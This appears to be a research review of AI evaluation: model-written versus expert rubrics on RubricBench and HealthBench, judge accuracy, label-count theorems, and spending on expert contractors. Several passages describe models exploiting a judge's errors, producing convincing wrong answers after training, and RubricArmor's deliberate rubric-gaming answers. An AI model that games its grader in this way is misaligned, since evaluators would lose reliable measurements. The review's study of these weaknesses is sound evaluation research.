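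One of the two answers is a partial converter presented as complete. The other explains that complete conversion isn't feasible and offers a converter for a limited set of queries. The second answer scores higher under the human-written rubric, but the first scores higher under the model-written one. Most of the model's criteria would be reasonable if the task were possible, but none of them checks whether it is.

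Another prompt, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate and forbids a calculation based on a guess. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3%. This case is more debatable, because many users would probably like a figure for a clearly stated 3%, with an offer to redo the calculation.

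The size of the gap varied greatly with the kind of prompt. These are the results for Gemini-3-Flash:

| Kind of prompt | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2% | 85.5% | 11.3 points |
| Science and math | 65.2% | 84.4% | 19.2 points |
| General chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 27.7 points |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 29.2 points |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 66.0 points |

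The gap is smallest for instruction following, where the prompt states most of what a good answer needs. It is largest for safety. For example, when asked for a sexualized story about a real celebrity, the model wrote criteria requiring the details the user wanted, so a refusal failed them. This happened partly because the model had no information about which requests the annotators thought an assistant should refuse. A developer could supply that policy once for all prompts. But safety prompts are only 7% of the set and account for less than 5 of the 27 points in the overall gap.

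Zhang and colleagues also compared the model-written criteria with the human-written ones. Across five ways of prompting a model for a rubric, the model-written criteria covered between 26% and 54% of the human-written ones. The method with the best coverage starts from general criteria that people had selected. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched no human-written criterion, and the researchers count these as hallucinations. That label is too harsh, because if a model writes 15 criteria and the annotators wrote five, two thirds of the model's list will go unmatched even if it includes all five. Low coverage is the more serious problem, since the missing criterion may be the one that decides between the answers.

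### Why accuracy stops near 85%

Even with human-written rubrics, no judge did much better than 85%. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues had two people and Gemini grade the same 100 pairs, using each kind of rubric:

| Grader | Human-written rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People using the human-written rubrics still disagreed with the original preference on 8% of pairs. Some of these pairs are probably close calls, and in others the rubric may omit what decided the original choice. Gemini disagreed on another 9%, so roughly half of its errors seem to come from misapplying the rubric. That split is approximate because the test had only 100 pairs.

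The judges' mistakes follow a few patterns. In one coding task, the rubric required a complete function that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but still chose that answer because it explained the problem better. In other cases, the judge counted satisfied criteria as if all were equally important, or invented a new criterion when both answers met the whole list. Marking some criteria as mandatory or adding weights, as the researchers suggest, might prevent some of these mistakes but would not fix judges' other weaknesses.

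People restricted to Gemini's rubrics reached only 61% accuracy, 31 points lower than with the human-written ones, which is the strongest evidence that the rubric was the main problem. Nobody tested the same people without a rubric, so we can't tell how much the human-written rubrics helped them and how much they would have noticed anyway.

### How far the result reaches

The 27-point gap applies to unusually difficult pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

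1. The prompt combined several requirements, which could include unstated ones.
2. The worse answer looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting, or sounded more confident or professional.
3. Judge models found at least two errors in the reasoning, such as invented steps or forgotten instructions.

This selection explains how DeepSeek-v3.2 could do worse than chance when it had no rubric, since features that often go with a good answer pointed to the worse one. The gap between the two kinds of rubric should be much smaller on ordinary prompts. If one pair in ten were this difficult and both kinds did equally well on the rest, the gap over all pairs would be 2.7 points.

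The annotation process also favored the human-written rubrics. Two people and a reviewer produced each rubric, and they left out whatever they disagreed about. A lawyer working alone would probably write a less reliable one. But the preferences came from earlier datasets, so the annotators weren't simply writing criteria to justify their own choices.

The annotators were experts in evaluating language models and knew the technical subjects involved, but the questions included no medical or legal ones for which a developer would hire a physician or an attorney. Noticing that a savings question lacks an interest rate requires care more than professional training. The results therefore support having people write criteria, but they don't show how often those people need to be specialists.

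The test used models from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since. Tkachenko and colleagues later used the same pairs to test several methods of writing rubrics, including Rubricon, and found accuracies from 52.4% to 59.8%. They counted only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 1, which should have made the task easier by leaving out close calls.

Rubricon had the highest score, but its lead over the other top methods could be chance, since the standard error was 1.9 points. One competitor, an AI agent that could choose its own procedure for writing a rubric, scored 59.3%. The best methods all used GPT-5.1, which had reached 54.6% with its own rubrics in the original test. The later study therefore shows that better procedures help only a little on these pairs, but it doesn't show how much a newer model would help.

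### Newer rubric writers and automatic repair

Some evidence on newer models comes from other sets of answer pairs. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models write rubrics and had a single judge, GPT-4.1-mini, apply all of them, so differences between the models come from the rubrics. They also tested an automatic repair method, RubricArmor.

JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Chat-Hard consists of difficult chat prompts.

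| Model that wrote the rubrics | JudgeBench | After repair | Chat-Hard | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 64.8% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 62.1% | 73.6% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 67.7% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 83.5% | 87.5% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.4% | 86.3% | 72.6% | 78.0% |

Before repair, the best rubric writer on JudgeBench was 24 points ahead of the worst. On Chat-Hard, the five models were within about three points of each other, and GLM-5.1, the best on JudgeBench, was last. A likely explanation is that a stronger model can work out the correct answer to a technical problem and include it in the criteria, but is no better at anticipating what people want from a chat reply. If so, progress in reasoning will reduce the need for human-written rubrics in science and coding sooner than in open-ended conversation.

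RubricArmor repairs a rubric by searching for ways to exploit it:

1. A model writes a bad answer intended to meet every criterion.
2. The judge checks that the answer earns full marks, and another model call confirms that it has a serious defect.
3. If both are true, a model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

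The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no change. In one example from the study, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name gives this answer full marks, so the repair adds a criterion about the location.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite writing the rubrics, repair raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of this gain disappeared when a model only described possible defects without writing an answer that contained them. Average accuracy was then 71.7%, and accuracy on Chat-Hard was lower than with the unrepaired rubrics. The lack of bad answers to learn from may also explain why repeated revision failed on RubricBench.

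The repaired rubrics worked better in training too. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 user requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% with repaired ones.

These experiments included no human-written rubrics, so we don't know how much of the gap the repair closed. The repair also depends on a model recognizing the defect. For the SQL prompt, the model that checks the bad answer would have to realize that a claim to handle every query must be false.

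### Studies that find smaller gaps

Some researchers have compared model-written and human-written rubrics without asking which answer they select. Ding (2026), in *ADARUBRIC*, studies AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, with programming interfaces or on computers. For each type of task, a language model writes a rubric with five dimensions, such as "Error Recovery", and describes five levels of performance for each. Five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5:

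| Rubric | Relevance | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic list (helpfulness, safety, fluency) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Manually written template for the field | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Model-written | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Expert-designed | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The model-written rubrics were 0.2 to 0.4 points behind the expert-designed ones and ahead of the manual templates. They also predicted human ratings of the agents' work better than a fixed template for the field did.

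But a rubric with a good rating can still lead to wrong verdicts. Ding reports that the model sometimes missed special cases that the experts included, such as how an agent handles a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) or limits on the number of requests. Such an omission only slightly lowers an overall rating for completeness, but it matters much more when two agents differ mainly in how they handle the CAPTCHA. Likewise, an expert might give the model's SQL rubric a decent rating for its technical detail, even though it led to the wrong choice.

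Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, compare the scores that rubrics produce. They use rubrics to train agents to avoid dangerous actions, and GPT-5.1 writes the criteria. To check its work, people revised its rubrics for 200 tasks and corrected criteria that were ambiguous, too permissive or inconsistent. The researchers then scored eight attempts at each task with both versions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average difference was 0.139 for harmless tasks, 0.186 for legitimate but risky ones and 0.067 for harmful ones. Half the tasks were harmful and a quarter belonged to each of the other groups, so the overall difference was

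0.25 × 0.139 + 0.25 × 0.186 + 0.5 × 0.067 = 0.115

When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times, the scores from two runs differed by 0.120 on average. Human revision of the rubrics changed the scores about as much as having the model write them again.

The revision still made a difference, because the human changes mostly made scoring stricter. Variation between runs is largely random, so much of it averages out over thousands of tasks, but consistent leniency doesn't. People also started from GPT-5.1's drafts, which may have anchored them. The format left less room for disagreement than a medical conversation does, because a program could check every type of criterion except whether the agent had refused.

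The differences were greatest for legitimate but risky tasks, where the agent has to be both helpful and careful. Similarly, in RubricBench, the models did worst when the prompt didn't state what the annotators cared about.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) also found a large gap between model-written and human-written rubrics, this time by comparing their text. Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for prompts from HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, and the study matched each criterion with the most similar one in the human-written rubric. Without examples, the model wrote rubrics that bore little resemblance to the human-written ones, capturing some of the general intent but few of the specific clinical requirements.

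The proposed remedy is to find similar prompts that already have human-written rubrics and show those rubrics to the model as examples, 20 at a time for HealthBench. This made the new rubrics more like the human-written ones and better at separating good answers from bad. It's a promising way to get more use from limited expert work, but it relies on a collection of expert rubrics in the same field, which somebody would first have to write for occupations that have none.

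*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, also uses human experts. One part trains models to write better text, using rubrics aligned with the experts. In another, an AI agent designs complete benchmarks, including the tasks, reference solutions and grading criteria. Working alone, the agent produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. For a benchmark on whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections, the score was 83.1 when a person had described the goal in one sentence and 65.9 when a person had written detailed instructions and selected the sources.

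A lower score is better here, since a test that models already pass can't show what they lack. The comparison is rough, because the agent worked alone only once and chose a different subject. It still suggests that a brief hint from an expert helps much less than a detailed specification, which takes longer to write.

### How weak rubrics can still train a model well

Model-written rubrics often point to the wrong answer, but they can still improve a model in training. Rubricon's rubrics did so despite doing poorly on RubricBench. The poor test results are therefore compatible with the finding that model-written rubrics nearly matched physicians' rubrics in training on HealthBench.

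One reason is that training averages over many verdicts. If the scores from two rubrics roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation r between them means that both rubrics prefer the same answer in this share of pairs:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Rubricon's rank correlation of 0.39 with physicians' rubrics corresponds to an r of about 0.4, which gives a 63% chance of picking the better answer in a pair. That is poor for judging a single pair, but if the errors are independent, the better kind of answer will win a majority of 100 such comparisons more than 99% of the time. A training run makes many thousands of comparisons, so even a weak preference for better answers can steadily improve the model.

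Errors that repeatedly favor the same kind of answer don't cancel out. In many RubricBench pairs, the worse answer is longer or more confident, and a rubric that prefers those answers will keep rewarding length or confidence. Answers also grew longer in the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. A rubric with this flaw may work well at first but make answers worse later.

Reference answers also help explain the difference. The near-tie with physicians came from rubrics that a model derived from clinicians' answers, while the models in RubricBench had only the prompt. In Tkachenko and colleagues' tests, one small rubric-writing model agreed better with legal and financial experts when it also received sample answers and the experts' step-by-step reasoning, with the correlation rising from 0.23 to 0.35. On HealthBench, where the extra material included expert-written answers, it rose from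 0.17 to 0.28. Some of this improvement comes from the sample answers alone, because the correlation also rose from 0.23 to 0.30 on consumer tasks, which had no expert material.

The judges also had different instructions. The HealthBench comparison used implicit scoring, in which the judge gives an overall mark, while the rubric-guided judges in RubricBench had to decide strictly by the checklist. If an answer falsely claims that an SQL converter can handle every query, a judge may lower its overall mark for that, but a judge following a strict checklist can penalize the claim only if a criterion covers it.

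RubricBench defines success by people's choices between answers, while HealthBench uses physicians' criteria, most of which reward an answer for including something. Models are fairly good at listing what to include, so their rubrics have an advantage on HealthBench. A trained model could score well on it without learning to say that a request is impossible or lacks essential information.

Given these results, a current model can probably write most of the rubric criteria for a technical question with a good reference answer. People can add more when a prompt is ambiguous, impossible or risky, because the model tends to turn the request into a checklist without questioning it. Having experts review every generated rubric, as Tkachenko and colleagues advise, would cover those cases, but a quick check of whether the request makes sense might catch many of them with less work. None of these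 studies measured how long such a check takes or how much of the gap it would close.

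## How many expert labels an AI judge still needs

A good rubric helps little if the judge misapplies it, and on RubricBench even judges with human-written rubrics reached only about 85% accuracy. To measure a judge's errors, a developer has experts grade some of the same answers, and each expert verdict is called a label. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the developer still needs at least half as many labels as without the judge.

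### Correcting a judge with a small set of labels

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's answers experts would accept. Experts grade 1,000 random answers. An AI judge grades the same 1,000 and another 20,000, which costs very little, but it may be too strict or too lenient. Dorner and colleagues study a correction method called prediction-powered inference, which combines the two sets of verdicts:

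estimate = S + λ · (T − t)

S is the share of the 1,000 answers that the experts accept, t is the share of the same answers that the judge accepts, and T is the share of the other 20,000 answers that the judge accepts. The number λ sets how much influence the judge has.

Suppose S is 79%, t is 66% and T is 68%. The judge is much stricter than the experts, but this does no harm because the formula uses only the difference between the judge's two figures. That 2-point difference suggests that the experts happened to get a slightly worse batch than usual, so with λ = 0.4 the estimate rises to 79 + 0.4 × 2 = 79.8%.

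How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's and the experts' verdicts on single answers. With the best choice of λ and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts,

variance of the estimate = (1 − ρ²) × variance with expert labels alone

The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the corrected estimate needs only 1,000 × (1 − ρ²) labels to be as precise as 1,000 labels without a judge. A correlation ρ of 0.5 saves 250 labels, and a correlation of 0.9 saves 810. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no verdicts unless it uses information about individual prompts.

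### Why a weaker judge saves so little

If experts accept 80% of a model's answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 80% of the time. It is also worthless, since it can't tell a good batch from a bad one. A judge has to beat that figure by a wide margin before it saves many labels. These are the results of the formula for such a model:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | ρ² | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
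|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 80% | – | 1,000 |
| Errs equally often on good and bad answers | 80% | 0.26 | 735 |
| Errs only by rejecting good answers | 80% | 0.38 | 625 |
| Errs equally often on good and bad answers | 90% | 0.53 | 468 |
| Errs equally often on good and bad answers | 95% | 0.73 | 268 |

The theorem covers the first three rows. If the judge agrees with experts at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model is correct, ρ² is at most 0.5, so at least 500 labels are still needed. For a model with 80% accuracy, the actual minimum is 625, and it approaches 500 only as the model's accuracy nears 100%.

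The limit is looser when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many can cut the number of expert labels to a quarter at best, or 250. The fourth row describes such a judge, which still needs 468 labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated how many labels AI judges could save on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judges never cut the number of labels needed by more than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. The savings on MMLU were often far smaller. They also report that in earlier applications, the method rarely helped more than collecting 50% more labels would have.

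Skipping the correction is risky even with an accurate judge. GPT-4 answers 84% of MMLU questions correctly. Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the answer key to rank a Claude model and several fictitious improved versions, which they made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. The better versions disagreed more often with GPT-4's wrong answers, so GPT-4 ranked the improved versions in reverse order.

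### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to measuring a model's average accuracy. It assumes that experts label a random sample correctly and that judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. A judge can reduce the number of labels further if checking is much easier than answering, or if the developer has plenty of data for training a specialized judge. A rubric or reference answer can also help, because it gives the judge information that the model lacks. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, reports that a rubric raised the correlation between an AI judge and expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627. By the formula above, an evaluation that needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge would need 958 with the judge alone and 607 with the judge and rubric.

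The theorem doesn't apply directly to training. Under GRPO, a judge that is equally strict with all answers to a prompt does no damage, so nobody has to estimate how strict it is. But training changes the answers, and models learn to exploit a judge's errors, so a measurement of the judge from the start of a run may be wrong by the end. Dorner and colleagues give no formula for how many labels a training run needs.

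### Reference answers and weaker judges

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a reference answer improves a judge. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 business and finance questions with answers. Each question took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected their reference answers, which GPT-4 had written. Fifteen of those 40 answers were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

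Six models then produced 1,200 responses, and people graded each one three times as correct or incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models also judged the responses, using no reference, a reference they had written themselves, or the human-written one. The table gives their agreement with the human graders as Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

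| Judge | No reference | Its own reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more often when it had human-written references than GPT-4o did without them. The gains were largest on questions the judge couldn't answer, where GPT-4o's agreement with people (κ) was 0.16 without a reference, 0.13 with a reference it wrote itself and 0.81 with a human-written one. Human-written references thus let the judge perform well above its own ability, which is how a judge avoids meeting the theorem's condition.

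When the judge and experts accept the same share of answers, κ equals the correlation ρ. So, as a rough estimate, using GPT-4o as the judge would cut the number of expert labels needed from 1,000 to about 780 without references and 540 with them. The references also took expert time, but unlike the labels, a developer can reuse them for later models.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit. The human graders had the same references as the judges and were told to grade as if the references were correct. Part of the gain therefore comes from humans and judges comparing the response with the same text. If a reference is wrong, both will make the same mistake and still agree.

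Krumdick and colleagues also tried references that GPT-4o had written and people had judged correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, κ across all five judges was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with the verified ones and 0.46 with none. Deliberately wrong references lowered it to 0.21. They conclude that verifying a model's answer is enough, which would save experts the work of writing one. But the people who verified GPT-4o's answers already had human-written references to check them against. The result is therefore better evidence that correct references help, whoever wrote them, than that correct ones can be identified with little expert work.

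### Physicians and AI graders on HealthBench

Finance questions with a single right answer are a favorable case, because experts can agree on the labels. For HealthBench, OpenAI published a set of physicians' verdicts for checking AI judges. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on training medical models, describes it as 29,511 judgments on whether an answer meets a criterion, covering 3,671 conversations, with two to five physicians making each judgment. The paper reruns the check with a new judge, Gemma-4-31B, and measures agreement by macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal importance so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians, who scored 0.672 against one another.

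A model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other just by giving the most common answer, so a higher agreement rate doesn't mean Gemma is a better doctor. Suppose that each physician departs at random from the prevailing view on 15% of criteria. Two physicians then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of criteria, while a judge that always gives the prevailing view agrees with each physician on 85%.

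The physicians' disagreement also complicates the label counts. The theorem assumes that every label is correct, but when physicians disagree, one physician's verdict is only a sample of medical opinion. A developer then has to pay several people to grade each answer, and some criteria may have no settled verdict.

The check has another gap. It covers only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations, and judges differ most on the criteria written for one conversation. *MeditronFO* compares scores for the same model, gpt-oss-120b, from three judges:

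| Judge | All of HealthBench | Hardest 1,000 conversations | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, as OpenAI reported | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and more lenient on the others, so shifting its scores by a constant can't make them match GPT-4.1's. Qwen gives nearly the same consensus score as GPT-4.1 but more than twice GPT-4.1's score on the hardest conversations. A judge could therefore pass the physicians' check and still score far too generously on the criteria that make up most of a rubric.

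Judges are also worse at catching errors than at giving general ratings. In another part of *MeditronFO*, a clinician reviewed 60 items of medical training data. Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed fairly well with the clinician's ratings on five broad criteria, but caught only three of the six items with factual errors and two of the four with unsafe recommendations. Ten errors are too few to estimate a precise rate, but missing half is a poor result for a medical judge.

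### Dropping criteria the judge scores inconsistently

Some of a judge's unreliability shows up without expert labels, because the judge gives the same answer different scores. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, had three models grade 100 answers to PRBench's legal and financial questions four times each. The total score differed between runs for 24% of the answers with GPT-6 Astra, 38% with Claude Opus 5 and 60% with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

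Their method, RAR², removes criteria that produce such noise during training. The model in training writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge checks every answer against every criterion five times. This example shows the number of passes out of five for four of the answers:

| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the filing deadline | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
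| Explains the risks clearly | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the judge had checked each answer only once, the second criterion might have produced pass, fail, pass, fail and looked as informative as the first. Five checks reveal that its verdicts are close to coin flips. For each criterion, the method splits the variation in the average verdict into two parts:

variance of the average = real differences between answers + (judge noise / 5)

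It keeps the criterion if there is at least a 0.55 probability that real differences account for at least half of the total. It always keeps criteria with a weight of at least 8, since an essential requirement shouldn't be dropped because it is hard for the judge to assess.

Yin and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way and compared them with models trained on all criteria, also with five checks each. On HealthBench, the smaller model scored 49.7% instead of 46.2%, and the larger one 74.3% instead of 69.7%. Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered the smaller model's score to 43.1%. The gain also depended on the threshold. It almost disappeared at 0.40, and at 0.70 the model did worse than with no filter.

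The same AI judge produced those scores, so a blind comparison by human experts is stronger evidence. Given answers from the two versions of the smaller model, the experts preferred the RAR² version on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the other on 9. On PRBench, they preferred the RAR² version on 79 questions and the other on 18.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. When the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's sampling, its verdicts became more stable but agreed with experts over 15% less. A judge that makes the same mistake five times passes the filter, so an expert is still needed to find the mistake.

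For this reason, Yin and colleagues also checked single verdicts against experts. They drew 100 training examples from each benchmark. Two experts labeled every verdict, and a third settled disagreements. The results for PRBench without the filter make it possible to apply the formula for label savings to real rubric verdicts:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
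| gpt-oss-120b | 72.2% | 833 |
| Hy4 preview | 75.4% | 775 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.6% | 639 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.9% | 602 |

All four judges agreed with experts more often than a judge that always gave the more common verdict, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply to them. They would still save less than half of the expert labels.

With the filter, agreement rose to between 95.9% and 98.2%. These figures are hard to accept. For gpt-oss-120b, the share of wrong pass-or-fail verdicts fell from 27.8% to 1.8%, although the filter dropped only about 15% of the verdicts. Even if every dropped verdict had been wrong, the remaining errors would have amounted to nearly 13% of the original verdicts. The experts' labels also varied with the judge. They passed 38.0% of the items in the comparison with gpt-oss-120b, but 36.0% of the same items in the comparison with Claude Opus 5. The experts may have seen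 the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which could explain the difference. Yin and colleagues do not report that the experts were blind to those verdicts.

### Reviewers who only approve

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz warns about this kind of check. Often, the judge scores an answer first and a person then confirms or corrects the score. Dietz argues that this anchors people to the machine's score, and cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which this order usually led people to agree with the machine even when it was wrong. Time pressure makes this tendency worse. If developers then use the resulting scores to improve the judge, they train it on mistakes of its own that people have approved.

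Dietz also sees problems with the obvious remedy, which is to have experts grade answers before seeing any machine score. This removes the machine's influence, but the task is tedious and people do it inconsistently. They interpret the rubric differently, overlook details in long answers and revise their standards as they go. Dietz would rather have experts list the pieces of information that matter for each request and have a language model look for them in the answers. This is very close to a human-written rubric with an AI judge, so Dietz's proposal moves expert labor from grading to writing criteria.

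The warning applies equally to the expert review of model-written rubrics that Tkachenko and colleagues recommend. If reviewers mostly approve what they see, the rubrics will have expert approval but few corrections.

No one seems to have answered Dietz directly, but some evidence suggests that review can work. Krumdick and colleagues found the 15 faulty MT-Bench references by going through GPT-4's answers one at a time, and ProfBench's reviewers asked for changes to 41.4% of criteria. Both reviews took place under better conditions than routine checking. Krumdick's team was looking for errors because others had already reported some, and the ProfBench reviewers were reading a colleague's draft rather than a machine's. Review is probably worth paying for when reviewers have time, something independent to compare the draft with, and a reason to expect mistakes. A developer can test this by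 planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### When to calibrate again

A new judge is the easiest change to handle because the old labels are still valid. The developer only has to run the new judge on the old answers, as long as those answers still resemble the ones the new judge will grade. The check of Gemma on HealthBench, for example, took no new physician time.

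A new model is harder. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can differ greatly from one model to the next, so an estimate for the last model doesn't carry over. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest correction of this kind, if the judge accepts a share p of good answers and a share f of bad ones, and accepts a share T overall, then

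true share of good answers = (T − f) / (p − f)

If the judge accepts 80% of right answers (p), 20% of wrong answers (f) and 68% of all answers (T), the model's estimated accuracy is 80%. Suppose a new model is also right 80% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing and the judge accepts 30% of them. T rises to 70%, and the old error rates give an estimate of 83.3%, over three points higher, even though the new model is no more accurate. Reinforcement learning pushes models to produce more convincing wrong answers, so developers need fresh labels most after training guided by the judge itself.

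Expert labels may be difficult to get. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, relies on human evaluators. Its researchers expect that it will become infeasible to add newer models without repeating the whole study, because they lose access to the experts who did the first round of evaluations.

A new subject or country also requires new labels. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench for Japan and repeats the judge check there. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items they both labeled in identical form (κ = 0.51). On 52 of the original English cases, the AI graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against physicians, lower than the 0.728 that physicians scored against one another. This is the opposite of the result for Gemma, although 52 cases is a small sample.

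Most checks are small. *BizSage* (2026), a system for business research, and *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, are two examples.

| Check | What people graded |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 29,511 judgments on 3,671 conversations, 2 to 5 physicians each |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 1,200 responses, 3 labels each |
| *JHealthBench-L* | 977 items, 2 physicians each |
| Yin and colleagues | 100 training examples per benchmark, 2 experts and an adjudicator |
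| *BizSage* | 100 outputs, 5 annotators each |
| *MoveBench* | 30 questions with 300 criteria |

If a judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 outputs, its true rate of agreement could be from about 72% to 88%. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to reject a terrible judge, but too small to reliably show that a decent one has become several points worse.

A larger check takes more expert time, but a manageable amount. The *No Free Labels* dataset lists a time for each label without giving a unit. If the unit is seconds, a sample of 47 labels took an average of about six and a half minutes each, so one expert could produce 1,000 labels in roughly 110 hours. That is far less than the 800 to 1,600 hours that went into ProfBench's 80 tasks. But repeating the check for ten successive models would take about 1,100 hours, or 550 if the judge halved the number of expert labels needed. Difficult answers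 with three graders each would take several times as long.

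## Spending on expert data and what it shows

The projects described so far each took a few hundred to a few thousand hours of expert work. AI developers as a whole buy far more. They rarely publish what they pay, but revenue figures from the companies that recruit the experts allow a rough estimate.

### Mercor's contractors and their hours

The most detailed figures are for Mercor. In July 2026, The Information, citing Mercor's financial documents, reported that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

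Most of this money goes to the experts. A Chinese summary of the report, by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds:

$614 million × 2/3 ≈ $410 million in six months

The true amount may be somewhat higher. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractor pay, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

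Converting this into hours requires an average rate of pay. Contrary Research, which profiles startups, gives an average of $85 an hour for Mercor's experts in October 2025. The rate may have changed since, so the table also shows rates of $30 and $150. A platform owned by Mercor's competitor Surge AI paid roughly $30, according to the feature article *Feeding the machine*, and Mercor has offered poets $150.

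| Assumed average pay | Hours in six months | Hours per week | Weekly hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 13.7 million | 526,000 | 17.5 |
| $85 | 4.8 million | 186,000 | 6.2 |
| $150 | 2.7 million | 105,000 | 3.5 |

The last column assumes that 30,000 people work through Mercor each week, which is the company's own figure as given in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an investigation of the industry. Six hours a week is plausible for a side job. The dollar amount is also plausible, because Contrary Research reports that Mercor was already paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025, which would come to over $270 million in six months.

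At $85 an hour, the contractors worked about 4.8 million hours in half a year, equal to about 4,600 full-time jobs. That is more than twice the 0.9 to 1.8 million hours estimated for filling the gaps in Mercor's benchmark map. At ProfBench's 10 to 20 hours per task, it would be enough for 240,000 to 480,000 tasks, while the seven public datasets contain 8,466. Much of the time went into other kinds of work, but the public datasets clearly represent a very small part of what developers buy.

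Mercor has kept growing. Sacra, a company that estimates private firms' revenue, puts Mercor's annualized gross revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) at $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion at the end of October. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). He also wrote that Mercor's network includes more than five million experts. If about 30,000 work in a given week, over 99% are inactive that week.

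The highest advertised rates are far above the average, so multiplying hours by the rates in job advertisements would greatly overstate the cost of expert labor. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Fortson's *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework* (2025) gives a range of $20 to $500 at Surge.

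### Other vendors and Chinese buyers

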